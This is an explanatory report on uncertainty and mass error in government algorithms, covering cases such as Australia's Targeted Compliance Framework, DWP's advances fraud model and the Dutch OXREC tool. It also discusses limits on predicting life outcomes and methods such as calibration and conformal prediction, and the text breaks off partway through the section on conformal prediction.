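# Uncertainty in the Algorithms Governments Use, and Safeguards Against Large-Scale Error

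## Algorithms in government and the kinds of uncertainty they carry

An algorithm is a set of rules that fixes a sequence of operations. In government, the word covers both rules that programmers write and rules that a computer derives from past records. Levy, Chasalow and Riley (2021) use it for both in *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector*, provided the software informs or carries out government action. Officials have trouble deciding what counts as an algorithm. A task force that New York City convened in 2018 could not agree during its first months on whether, for instance, an Excel spreadsheet counted.

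The wish for systematic, quantified government goes back at least to the Second World War, but software now handles much more of the state's ordinary business. It pays benefits, assesses tax, selects people to investigate, forecasts what policies will cost and, lately, drafts papers for ministers. Any of these outputs may be wrong. A caseworker who misreads a rule makes some bad decisions before a colleague notices, but a program containing the same misreading applies it to everyone whose case it handles, as happened in Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

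### Four kinds of system

The simplest systems apply fixed rules to the facts of a case to determine an entitlement or a penalty, and often the software also carries out the decision. The last step of Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework works this way. Since 2018, the framework has enforced what unemployed people must do in return for income support. Job seekers collect demerits for missed appointments or job searches, and a third failure in the "penalty zone" puts their payment at risk of cancellation. An official decides whether the person had a reasonable excuse. Once the official records that there was none, the computer cancels the payment.

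Scoring systems use patterns in past cases to assign a number to an individual. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses one for advances, which people can request while they wait for their first payment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. According to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's public record of the tool, the model uses claim data to estimate the probability that a request is fraudulent, and staff review the requests it rates as high risk.

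Simulation and forecasting models use a description of an economy, a population or a transport network to estimate the overall effects of a policy. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's official forecaster, uses such models to project growth, tax receipts and borrowing, and the Chancellor sets budgets based on the results. These forecasts aren't used to decide individual cases, but a bad one affects almost everyone through taxes and spending.

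Language models take in text and return text. In 2025 the Scottish Government used Consult, a tool the UK government built to sort consultation responses into themes, to process more than 2,000 responses to a consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Officials and ministers read this sort of output and act on it.

An auditor can, in principle, read fixed rules line by line, but learned models are often black boxes. *The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025), the official guidance for UK government analysts, uses that term for models whose inner workings nobody can easily see or explain.

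### From data to appeal

A request for an advance can go wrong at any of its seven stages: data, model, output, threshold, official, action and appeal.

DWP trained its model on the characteristics of claims and the outcomes of past advances. If staff misjudged some of those old cases, the training data treated their mistakes as correct. Someone also had to choose what the model should predict, and that choice can matter more than the statistical method. Santa Clara County in California developed a tool that scores homeless people on how likely they are to become expensive users of public services within a year, so that the highest scorers get priority for permanent housing. Levy and colleagues call choosing cost as the target an ethical decision, since a young person who costs little now may cost and suffer more over the long term.

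An algorithm's output is usually a *point estimate*, a single number or label without a range around it. Gray (2024), in *Speculations on Uncertainty and Humane Algorithms*, describes a medical tool that gives a patient a 31% chance of having sleep apnoea. The tool shows 31% whether the evidence supports a range of 29% to 33%, in which case a doctor can rely on the figure, or 5% to 95%, in which case the figure is useless.

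A *threshold* is the cut-off that turns a number into an action. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, reports that DWP staff review the requests that score above it. A genuine request that the model flags is a *false positive*, and a fraudulent one that it lets through is a *false negative*. Lowering the threshold catches more fraud but also stops more honest people, so the right setting depends on how much harm each mistake does. Gray's example is a tool that predicts suicide attempts, where many false alarms may be annoying but a single miss may be catastrophic. The balance looks different for advances. DWP paid 1.4 million of them in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion, so the average loss from a fraudulent advance is perhaps £570. A false positive delays the claimant's payment by a median of one day if staff then approve the request; otherwise the claimant loses the whole advance.

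The number of flagged people who are honest depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of all requests that are fraudulent. DWP describes its model as around three times more effective at identifying fraud risk than a random sample. Suppose that means three times the refusal rate. If officials refuse 2 in every 100 requests from the random sample, they refuse 6 in every 100 that the model flags, and the other 94 people had done nothing to justify the check. If they refuse 20 in every 100 from the random sample, they refuse 60 in every 100 flagged, and the number of people checked without justification falls to 40.

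The official who reviews a request does not see its score or know whether the model sent it, and DWP mixes in randomly selected requests as a control group. This is a sensible guard against officials deferring to the model. But DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the tool, counts a referral as correct whenever the official refused the payment, including when the official wrongly refused an honest claimant. Even by this measure, the assessment found a problem. The model referred some age groups more often than claimants aged 35 to 44, although officials refused a smaller share of the referrals from those groups. DWP said it would retrain the model.

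A claimant can appeal against a refusal in the ordinary way or make another request. There is no separate process for challenging the model, so an appeal contests the official's decision, not the score. DWP says a human always decides. That seems right for referrals, but in its own record the department also refers to requests that are "approved automatically", so software appears to decide at least some approvals.

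### Chance, lack of knowledge and deep uncertainty

Two requests for an advance can match in every field DWP holds, even though one is honest and the other is not. No model that uses only those fields can tell them apart. The uncertainty that remains even with the right model, given the information available, is called *chance variation*, or aleatory uncertainty. Budget forecasts have it too, because a cold winter or a few unusually large tax payments will change the total in ways no forecaster could have known about.

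*Lack of knowledge*, or epistemic uncertainty, is the part that better data, measurement or models could reduce. The claimant may belong to a type of household that rarely appears in the training records. Gray describes the equivalent in lending, where a cautious algorithm turns down applicants from minority groups because it has little data on those groups. The applicants may be good risks, but the algorithm cannot return "don't know", so it rejects them. In the forecast, lack of knowledge includes the size of the economy last quarter, an estimate that statisticians will revise, and how strongly people will respond to a new tax. *Sources of uncertainty*, a guide for analysts, explains that modellers fill such gaps with assumptions.

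*Deep uncertainty* exists when experts cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the possible outcomes. The DMDU Society, an association for people who study decisions made under deep uncertainty, also includes disagreement over which consequences matter and how much. Deep uncertainty rarely arises in a single benefit claim but often does in a long-range national forecast, because economists may hold incompatible views of how a pandemic or a break in trade relations will reshape the economy. Most passenger forecasts for the Channel Tunnel, for example, left out competition from low-cost airlines and the way ferry operators would change their prices in response. The tunnel opened in 1994, and twenty years later it had still not carried the predicted numbers. A bigger survey of ferry passengers would have made the forecasts more precise but would not have corrected these omissions.

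The line between chance and lack of knowledge is less firm than the definitions suggest. Someone who knew a coin's full physical state could predict a toss with some success, even though coin tosses are the textbook case of chance. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes that the distinction has a clear meaning only within a given model, and *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the same point about dice. DWP could perhaps tell the two matching requests apart if it also had the claimants' bank records. Whether an agency calls its remaining errors irreducible therefore depends partly on what data it has chosen, or has the legal power, to collect.

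Walker, Harremoës and colleagues (2003) note in *Defining Uncertainty* that more research can increase uncertainty by uncovering complications nobody had suspected. Their scale of uncertainty runs from statistical uncertainty, through scenarios (plausible futures to which nobody can attach a probability), to total ignorance. They also warn, in a point relevant to most government models, that an analyst who reports only statistical uncertainty is assuming that the model describes the world reasonably well and that its data resemble the cases to come.

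### Uncertain estimates and plain mistakes

In April 2022 the Australian parliament changed "must" to "may" in the law behind the Targeted Compliance Framework. The law had required the authorities to reduce or cancel a job seeker's payment if the person persistently failed to meet requirements and had no reasonable excuse. After the change, an official had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate for that person, but nobody changed the software or told staff to do anything differently. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), 964 people lost their income support unlawfully before the department paused these cancellations in July 2024.

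The computer applied its rule exactly, without estimating anything, but the rule no longer matched the law. An earlier coding mistake in the same framework, which the department's IT team found in April 2020, had kept an estimated 1,165 job seekers in the penalty zone for too long. A prediction interval, a range meant to contain the true outcome in a stated share of cases, would have exposed neither fault, because it describes how widely outcomes may vary if the model and the code are sound.

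Walker and colleagues classify software bugs as "model technical uncertainty" and cite the early Pentium processor that got some of its arithmetic wrong. This is reasonable for a modeller listing everything that might spoil a result. It is less useful for designing safeguards, because a statistician looking at error bars will not find a bug or code that follows an outdated statute. A programmer has to test the code, and a lawyer has to check it against current law.

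*The AQuA Book* makes a related distinction between verification, which checks that an analysis meets its specification, and validation, which checks that it suits its purpose. Software that still matched a specification from 2018 could pass verification but produce unlawful results every time it ran. Checks can also miss errors. England's Department for Education, for example, made an error in its school funding allocations for 2024–25 that its quality assurance did not detect.

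Sometimes the software works and its use is legal, but the rule it applies is bad. Stanford Medical Center's system for allocating Covid-19 vaccines put senior administrators ahead of frontline staff, and the hospital blamed a "very complex algorithm". Levy and colleagues observe that the algorithm had done exactly what the decision-makers' rules required.

### What makes an error catastrophic

The harm from a mass error depends on how many people it affects, how badly it hurts each of them, whether the harm can be undone, and how long the error goes unnoticed. An error is catastrophic when these factors combine to produce harm that ordinary correction cannot repair. Such an error need not be rare or surprising. *Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt, 2024) deals with extreme events that are hard to predict, but advocacy groups had warned about automation in the Australian framework since it began.

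The Australian case affected only 964 people in a system with a caseload of around 700,000, but the Ombudsman judged that losing the payment could be "catastrophic" for an individual. Outside exceptional circumstances, the standard payment is at most A$836.50 a fortnight, below the estimated poverty line of A$978 for a single adult. The government has since set aside money for compensation, according to *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* from the employment department (DEWR). Compensation can replace lost income, but it can't reverse an eviction that happened in the meantime.

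*The AQuA Book* tells analysts to rate risk by the likelihood of an error and the size of its effect, and adds that the effect is usually beyond the analyst's control. With an automated system, the effect also grows for as long as the error goes unnoticed. The unlawful cancellations ran for about 27 months and affected some 36 people a month on average. InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* reports that the department had draft legal advice about the risk in March 2024, and the pause came in July. At the average rate, more than a hundred people would have lost their payments in between.

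The consequences of an error rate depend on how many decisions a system makes. Suppose a system gets 1% of its decisions wrong, its errors are independent, and a person needs half an hour to recheck a case.

| | 100 cases | 5 million cases |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wrong decisions | 1 | 50,000 |
| Likely range | 0 to 3 | about 49,600 to 50,400 |
| Time to recheck every case | 50 hours | 2.5 million hours |

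An agency with 100 cases has a better than one-in-three chance of making no errors, and one person can recheck them all in under two weeks. If it has 5 million cases, it will almost certainly make tens of thousands of errors, and finding them all would take about 1,500 full-time staff a year, so in practice it waits for people to complain.

When wrongdoing is rare, a larger share of the cases a detection system flags are innocent. Suppose that 1% of the 5 million claims are fraudulent and that the system correctly classifies 99% of both honest and fraudulent claims. It catches 49,500 of the 50,000 fraudulent claims, but it also flags 1% of the 4.95 million honest ones, which is another 49,500. Half of the flagged claims are therefore honest, even though the system is 99% accurate.

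Outsiders cannot easily do this calculation for the Advances model, because DWP withholds the number of requests it scores. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* puts the figure at around one million people in a year. If that is right, each percentage point added to the false positive rate would put up to 10,000 more honest people under suspicion.

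## How well people's futures can be predicted

A scoring system can identify people who will, for example, lose a job or leave school early only if its data distinguishes them from everyone else. When their records look much like other people's, a more sophisticated algorithm doesn't help much, and the agency using the scores acts on many false positives. Researchers test how predictable an outcome is by withholding known results from a model and comparing its predictions with those results.

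Researchers often report accuracy as *R-squared* (R²), which compares a model's errors with the errors from guessing the average for everybody. To calculate it, they divide the sum of the model's squared errors by the sum of the squared errors from guessing the average, then subtract the result from 1. A perfect model scores 1, a model that does no better than guessing the average scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0.

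R² is based on squared errors, so a low score overstates how much a model reduces the typical error. Suppose that guessing the average income for every household gives a typical error of £10,000. A model with an R² of 0.2 removes a fifth of the squared error, but the typical error falls by only about 11%, to √0.8 × £10,000, or about £8,940. Halving the typical error requires an R² of 0.75.

### Hundreds of outcomes at age 15

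Most studies of predictability cover a handful of outcomes. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset…*, tried to predict 484 outcomes at age 15 from information collected between birth and age 9. Their data came from a long-running survey of children born in large US cities between 1998 and 2000, which oversampled children of unmarried parents. Parents, carers, teachers and the children themselves answered questions, and the models could draw on more than 15,000 variables. The outcomes ranged from household income and school suspensions to how often the teenager ate breakfast.

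For each outcome the team trained up to 15,160 models, from simple regressions to neural networks. They picked the best one using some of the families and scored it on others, because luck would have inflated its score on the first group.

The median R² was 0.03, which makes the typical error about 1.5% smaller than the error from guessing the average. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. The team also compared each model with a regression on the single variable most closely related to the outcome. The median gain in R² over this regression was 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the gain was only 0.06.

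A few outcomes were much easier to predict. The model scored 0.63 for whether the child's main carer was married to the other biological parent, 0.62 for the teenager's height, 0.59 for body mass index and 0.53 for household income. For height, a simple model with two variables did as well as the full machine learning procedure. The simple model scored 0.33 with one variable and 0.62 when the researchers added the child's height percentile at age 9.

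Outcomes concerning only a parent had a median R² of 0.11, compared with 0.02 for those concerning only the teenager. Scales that combine several answers were also a little easier to predict than single questions, probably because random errors in the answers partly cancel out.

The median of 0.03 is for a list of survey questions, such as whether the home was dark inside, and few agencies would want to predict the answers to most of them. Agencies also tend to predict weeks or months ahead, not six years, and they have records on far more people, though often with less detail about each. But the test was easier than real use in one respect, because the models learned from and predicted the same group of children at the same age. An agency's model is used on later cases, which may differ from the data it was built on (*distribution shift*).

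The study follows the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition on the same survey whose organisers published the results in 2020. In the Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes at age 15. The best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for lay-offs, and the winners only modestly outperformed a four-variable regression designed by an expert. On the outcomes that both projects predicted, Cantrell and colleagues' automated procedure scored about as well as the Challenge winners, so careless modelling is less likely to explain the low scores.

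### Missing information or chance

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2026), Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that the Challenge cannot establish that lives are inherently unpredictable. That would require showing that the models came close to the best possible use of the data, and that no missing or badly measured variable explains the errors. But 4,242 families is a small sample for nearly 13,000 variables, and the survey certainly missed things. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). One girl had earned better grades than the models predicted because she had strong support from people outside her immediate family, which the survey had not recorded. Other predictions failed because of events that happened after the last survey interview.

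Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, turn this into a general argument. They split the error in a prediction into four parts:

error = mismeasured or missing inputs + mismeasured outcome + imperfect model + chance

Better research can shrink the first three, but nobody can observe the fourth directly. As with DWP's two matching requests, what counts as chance depends on the information available, so nobody can know how close current models are to the limit.

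This is correct, but it gives an agency little to rely on. The agency has to act on the records it holds now, and if the limit on prediction is unknown, nobody can promise that next year's model will be much better.

Researchers can use population registers to test whether more data would improve predictions. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition in which 147 researchers predicted who in the Netherlands would have a child between 2021 and 2023. The registers covered all of the nearly 6 million residents aged 18 to 45 and recorded their work, taxes, education, housing and families, mostly going back to the mid-1990s. A separate survey had known outcomes for only 1,382 people.

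The organisers scored the entries by F1, which combines the share of people who had a child that a model finds with the share of its predicted parents who had one. The best register model scored 0.59 out of a possible 1. It found 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of the people it predicted would have a child did. The best survey model scored 0.76. Part of that lead came from a higher birth rate in the survey sample, but the survey model also did better when both models predicted the same people.

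The survey had asked people whether they intended to have a child, which the registers do not record. A simple model using only that answer scored 0.64, higher than anything the teams achieved with the registers. More records would not have made up for the missing answer, since the register model barely improved after the first 100,000 people. Newer methods did not make up for it either, as a fine-tuned large language model and a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) trained on life histories both scored 0.57.

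Sivak and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how much of the error was due to chance. Everyone in the simulated population acts on a fixed intention, and only conception, pregnancy loss and contraceptive failure are random. A model given everyone's exact intentions scores between 0.88 and 0.96 for the register sample, depending on how many births result from contraceptive failure. So the biology of reproduction explains only part of the shortfall. Including luck in work and relationships, which the simulation leaves out, would lower the highest possible score, while better medical data might raise it.

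Predictions may improve. The Dutch competition closed in October 2024, and language models have improved a great deal since then. Cantrell and colleagues did not test newer models pretrained on many different data tables. New kinds of data may matter more. *Large language models predict cognition and education…* (2025) used childhood essays by people born in Britain in 1958. Some outcomes are also easier to predict than others. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a study of people in their 40s in which predictions of hourly wages reached an R² of 0.53, although total income and employment status remained hard to predict. But a government that wants to use childhood essays or people's plans for a family has to collect them first, and many citizens would object.

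### The case against predictive optimization

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) raise seven objections to *predictive optimization*, including low accuracy. They define the term as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. The definition excludes fixed rules, such as those of Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, and software that sends police patrols to particular areas. DWP's Advances model is a borderline case because it estimates whether a request is fraudulent now.

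Their first objection is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A student may be likely to drop out because she plans to move to another city, and extra tutoring will not change that. The predicted outcome may also differ from the one that matters. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but the data record who was arrested, which depends partly on where the police patrol.

A decent model can become harmful when it is used on a population that differs from the one in its data (distribution shift). Developers built the Public Safety Assessment, a US tool used before trial, on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some of the places that now use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so its thresholds lead courts to detain too many people. COMPAS, another US tool for predicting reoffending, had access to 137 variables but was about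 as accurate as a simple model with two.

The remaining objections concern fairness, appeals and gaming. If an event is more common in one group than another, a model whose probabilities match how often it happens in each group generally cannot also have the same false positive rate for both. People can challenge a score only if someone explains it and reviews the case, and doing this properly uses up much of the money that automation was meant to save. People also respond to being scored. A proposed formula for allocating kidneys would have improved people's chances of a transplant if their own failed at a younger age, which would have given patients less reason to look after their kidneys.

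Wang and colleagues checked eight prominent systems against all seven objections and found at least partial evidence in each of the 56 combinations. Some of this evidence is indirect. For Velogica, a life insurance tool, the evidence for all seven objections comes from similar systems or from the researchers' own analysis. They blame developers' secrecy, which is plausible. They chose systems that are widely used and have serious consequences, so the results don't show how common these faults are among ordinary government tools. They conclude that developers and agencies should have to show that such a system is not harmful before they use it, instead of leaving critics to prove that it is.

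Defenders of prediction answer that agencies rarely have a perfect alternative, since without a model they use eligibility categories or a caseworker's judgement. Wang and colleagues present this case fairly, citing Johnson and Zhang, who argue that officials often write eligibility rules from vague goals, use crude cut-offs and never test whether the rules work. Even a weak prediction can do better than such a rule. Kleinberg and colleagues add that some decisions need only a prediction. For example, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know whether it will rain, and carrying one does not affect the weather.

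Wang and colleagues reply that few policy problems resemble deciding whether to carry an umbrella, because officials usually need to know what their action will change. They add that formulas simple enough to work out by hand often predict as well as machine learning. Where nobody can predict well, they suggest, an agency could hold a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard.

Some evidence supports the defenders. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) found that giving help to the people at highest predicted risk tends to do more good than handing it out at random. This is a weak test, because existing rules are seldom random. In simulations, choosing the people who would benefit most did much better, but real datasets often contained too little information to identify them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in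 Social Systems* (2025) adds that there can be moral reasons to put people at high risk first, even if others would gain more.

A model with a low R² can also be useful when the outcome is a yes-or-no event. Suppose half the population has a 10% risk of eviction and the other half has a 30% risk. A model that gives everyone the correct risk has an R² of only 0.06, because people with the same risk have different outcomes. Yet an agency that offers help to the high-risk half reaches 75% of the people who would otherwise be evicted, compared with 50% if it chose half the population at random. Scores are also difficult to compare across events that differ in how common they are, according to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach…*. In the Challenge data, 23% of cases involved job training but only 6% involved eviction.

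The disagreement is therefore largely about what to compare a model with. An R² of 0.06 is no reason to reject a model if the existing rule does worse, but an agency that has never measured how well that rule predicts cannot know whether the model is an improvement.

### What a weak prediction is worth

The value of a prediction also depends on how many people an agency can afford to see. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, consider a programme that wants to find the worst-off share β of a population and can screen a share α. They define the value V as the share of the worst-off people whom the screening reaches. If outcomes and prediction errors both follow a bell curve, then

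V = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); ρ) / β

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the population into a cut-off on a standard bell curve, and ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes, which equals √R². Φ₂ is the probability that two quantities with that correlation both fall below their cut-offs.

Suppose an agency wants to find the worst-off fifth of a population and can screen a fifth, so both cut-offs are −0.84. If its model has an R² of 0.25, then ρ = 0.5 and Φ₂ is 0.087. Dividing by 0.2 gives 0.436, so the agency finds about 44% of the people it is looking for. Among 10,000 people, it would reach about 870 of the 2,000 worst off, compared with 400 under random selection.

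| | R² | Share screened | Share of worst-off fifth found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| Very weak model | 0.03 | 20% | 27% |
| Starting point | 0.25 | 20% | 44% |
| Better model | 0.45 | 20% | 54% |
| More screening | 0.25 | 40% | 69% |

The *prediction-access ratio* is the gain from screening more people divided by the gain from better prediction. In this example, screening another 20% of the population adds 25 percentage points, and raising R² by 0.2 adds 11, so the ratio is about 2.4. The agency should pay for more screening unless it costs more than 2.4 times as much as the better model. The agency needs to know both costs to use the ratio, because the two changes are measured in different units and can't be compared directly.

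Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues show that screening slightly more people often helps at least as much as an equally small improvement in prediction. This holds when the model's R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the target group is 3% to 50% of the population, and the agency can screen no more people than the target group contains. Better prediction matters most when the model explains almost none of the variation in outcomes, or when it is nearly perfect and the agency can screen almost everyone in need.

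In a study of records from 274,515 German jobseekers, a model trained on periods of unemployment that began in 2010 and 2011 predicted the length of those that began in 2015 with an R² of 0.15. About 15% of the cases lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment. Screening the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted unemployment found 28% of these cases, and screening 25% found 56%. An employment office would have to screen about 40% to find three-quarters of them. A small decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper did only slightly worse than the full model, so an office might do better to use the tree and spend the savings on more caseworkers.

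The result applies where screening someone who turns out not to need help does no harm. This is roughly true of an interview about job training, but not of fraud checks, where each extra person screened may wait longer for money. In the example of 10,000 people, doubling the screening raises the number checked unnecessarily from about 1,130 to 2,620. The formula also measures how many people are found, not how many are helped, so an office that held more interviews but had nothing to offer would still score well.

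Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, show that when help is allocated by strict ranking, the ratio between two groups' chances of getting it can grow without limit as resources shrink. People just below the cut-off get nothing, even though an equally accurate model might have placed them above it (*predictive multiplicity*).

### From persons to societies

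Forecasting a total can be easier than forecasting a person. Suppose that each of a million people has an independent 15% chance of having a child within three years. Nobody can predict which of them will, but the total will very probably fall within 700 of 150,000, because individual luck mostly cancels out in a large population. If a recession lowers everyone's chance to 14%, however, the total will drop by about 10,000, because a change that affects everyone does not cancel out.

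The legal scholar Cass Sunstein believes that changes of this sort set a lasting limit on what AI can predict. *The AI Calculation Debate* (Sunstein, 2024) builds on the work of Friedrich Hayek, an economist who opposed central planning. In a 1964 essay, Hayek argued that when the parts of a system influence one another, the system can become so complex that nobody can work out why events happened, let alone what will happen next. Sunstein's examples include Taylor Swift, whose worldwide success he thinks no AI could have predicted in 2005. He attributes this to missing data rather than randomness, because her success depended on a vast number of people who influenced one another, and nobody could have collected the data needed to trace those influences.

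According to *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, The Regulatory Review's summary of his paper, he concedes that a system with complete information might predict even very complex events. He also concedes that a powerful model with rich data might give an accurate range of probabilities, and that such ranges may narrow, though for some questions never by enough to be useful. A reliable range may be all that much of government needs. A finance ministry that has one can set aside a reserve without knowing which shock will come. If nobody can supply a range, the ministry can still look for policies that work tolerably well in many futures.

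Sunstein's evidence is weaker for societies than for individuals. He relies on the Fragile Families Challenge, which tested predictions about individual families using a fairly small sample. The teams were predicting six years ahead, which is harder than predicting the following year, as described in the summary.

Yan and Rahal agree with him that the available information limits prediction, but they think nobody can know where that limit is. In *Imperfect Oracle*, Sunstein (2025) argues that AI will fail at some predictions "not today, not tomorrow, and not the day after, either". To support this, he must show that the missing data will stay missing. He is convincing about Taylor Swift's success, since no survey in 2005 could have recorded how millions of future listeners would influence one another. His argument is less convincing for births, where one survey question made a large difference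 to the predictions.

Others doubt that Hayek's case against planning survives modern computing. In *AI and Political Economy*, Robson and Tosi quote the economist Daron Acemoglu, who asks whether Hayek would accept central planning if planners had vastly more computing power, and the legal scholar Feng Xiang, who claims that AI offers a real alternative to market signals. Economists in Hayek's tradition reply that more computing power would not be enough, because much of what planners would need to know, such as what people would pay for a product that does not exist yet, emerges only as people trade and experiment.

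### Predictions that change the outcome

A forecast can also change what it describes. If a government predicts a fuel shortage, drivers may fill their tanks and cause one. *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* explains how this happens with individuals, using two cases, one of which is a prediction of long unemployment that fulfils itself. Suppose an employment office gives less help to people it considers unlikely to find work. They stay unemployed for longer, and the office's records then match the model's prediction.

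In the second case, acting on a prediction of low risk makes the prediction wrong. Wang and colleagues describe a hospital model that rated patients with asthma as less likely to be readmitted. The rating matched the records only because hospitals had been sending these patients to intensive care. If staff relied on the rating to send them to an ordinary ward instead, more of them would be readmitted.

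One remedy is to include the prediction's effect in the model, so that it forecasts what will happen after people react. This may restore accuracy, but *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* warns that the results are often undesirable. The employment office, for example, could make its predictions more accurate by refusing all help to the people it expects to fail.

An agency may want its predictions to be wrong. If a school gives extra teaching to students with a high predicted risk of dropping out, and most of them then graduate, the model will look inaccurate. The teaching may have worked, or the students may never have been at much risk. To find out which, the school has to compare them with similar students who did not get the extra teaching. Ideally, it would allocate the places by lot.

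## Measuring the uncertainty in a model's output

An agency that has built or bought a scoring model can check whether the model's probabilities are right, how far off its predictions tend to be, and whether an equally accurate model would have given the same people different results. All three checks require cases with known outcomes that were not used to build the model.

### Calibration

A model has good *calibration* if events happen as often as its probabilities imply. To test this, an analyst groups people with similar predicted probabilities and counts how many in each group had the outcome. If the model gave 100 people a 20% chance of reoffending and only 10 did, it overestimated their risk. The test needs large groups. Even when 20% is the correct risk, the number of reoffenders will usually be between 12 and 28 in a group of 100, and between 175 and 225 in a group of 1,000.

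The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect model scores 0. In the example, each of the 10 reoffenders contributes (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and each of the other 90 people contributes (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, so the average is 0.10. Predicting 10% for everyone would have scored 0.09. The difference of 0.01 is the square of the calibration error, which was 10 percentage points, or 0.1.

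If 20 of the 100 had reoffended, as predicted, the score would have been 0.16. That is worse than 0.10, even though the probability was exactly right, because an event with a 20% chance is harder to predict than one with a 10% chance. Brier scores from places with different base rates therefore can't be compared directly.

A well-calibrated model isn't necessarily useful. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, points out that a model can ignore everything about a person, give everybody the base rate, and still be perfectly calibrated. In the earlier example, half the population has a 10% risk of eviction and the other half has 30%. Giving everyone 20% produces a Brier score of 0.16, and giving everyone their correct risk produces 0.15. Both sets of predictions are calibrated, but an agency can use only the second to decide whom to help.

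Analysts therefore also measure how well a model ranks people, usually with the *area under the curve* (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

The Dutch probation service's use of OXREC, a tool that predicts reoffending within two years, shows why an agency needs both measures. According to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), a 2026 report by the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security, the developers built OXREC on records of Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009. The Dutch service used it on prisoners, convicted people outside prison, and suspects. When the developers tested it on Dutch data, the predicted risks were too high and the AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden. They then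 lowered everyone's risk in the same way, which can correct the average but doesn't change how people are ranked by risk.

A correct average can also hide errors in opposite directions. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 people a 20% risk.

| | People | Predicted reoffenders | Actual reoffenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 | 160 | 120 |
| Group B | 200 | 40 | 80 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |

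The model is perfectly calibrated overall, but it overstates the risk in group A by a third and understates the risk in group B by half. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) shows that such errors can make a calibrated model harmful. In its example, using the model to decide whom to treat is better for the whole population than treating everyone or no one. But the men would be better off if doctors treated none of them, and the women would be better off if doctors treated all of them.

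OXREC had errors of this kind. The original version gave people with a severe mental illness a higher risk, but the Dutch version treated everyone as if they had no such illness, so people who had one got scores that were too low. The Dutch version also left out migration background and instead gave every person 30.75% of the weight for that variable, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had a migration background. The Inspectorate accepts such substitutions for estimating the risk of a whole population, but says they cause errors when the service scores individuals. The service should have retrained the model without the missing variables.

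The service's software had also swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners since 2018. Checking the calibration of the live scores separately for each group could have exposed this once two years of outcomes were available. Using simulations, the Inspectorate estimated that all these faults together put about 21% of cases in the wrong risk category for general reoffending, two-thirds of them in a category that was too low. The Inspectorate compared the scores with those of a correctly applied OXREC, not with what people went on to do, so DutchNews.nl (2026) misread the estimate when it reported that the system "gets it wrong 20% of the time". The service, which used the tool in some 44,000 cases a year according to DutchNews.nl, has since paused it.

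Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) note in *Unequal Uncertainty* that developers rarely assess calibration for the whole population, let alone within groups. The Dutch service also uses STATIC-99R, a tool for men who have committed sexual offences. Researchers have tested how well it ranks these men by risk in the Netherlands but have not tested its calibration there, so nobody knows whether a Dutch offender with a score of 6 belongs in the "high risk" category.

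### Prediction intervals

When a model predicts a quantity, such as how many weeks someone will be unemployed, the agency needs to know how large the error may be. *Conformal prediction* uses the model's errors on held-out cases to put an interval around each new prediction. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out the simplest version. Suppose an employment office has 99 held-out cases and wants intervals that contain the true length of unemployment 90% of the time. Its analyst would:

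1. Fit the model on other cases.
2. Use it to predict each of the 99 held-out cases, and record the size of each error, ignoring its direction.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90, rounding up if the result is not a whole number.
4. Add this error to each new prediction, and subtract it, to get the two ends of the interval.

If the 90th smallest error is 14 weeks and the model predicts 30 weeks for a new jobseeker, the interval runs from 16 to 44 weeks.

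The method relies on the new case being drawn from the same population as the 99 others. If it is, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking of all the errors, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The formal guarantee is

P(the interval contains the true outcome) ≥ 1 − α

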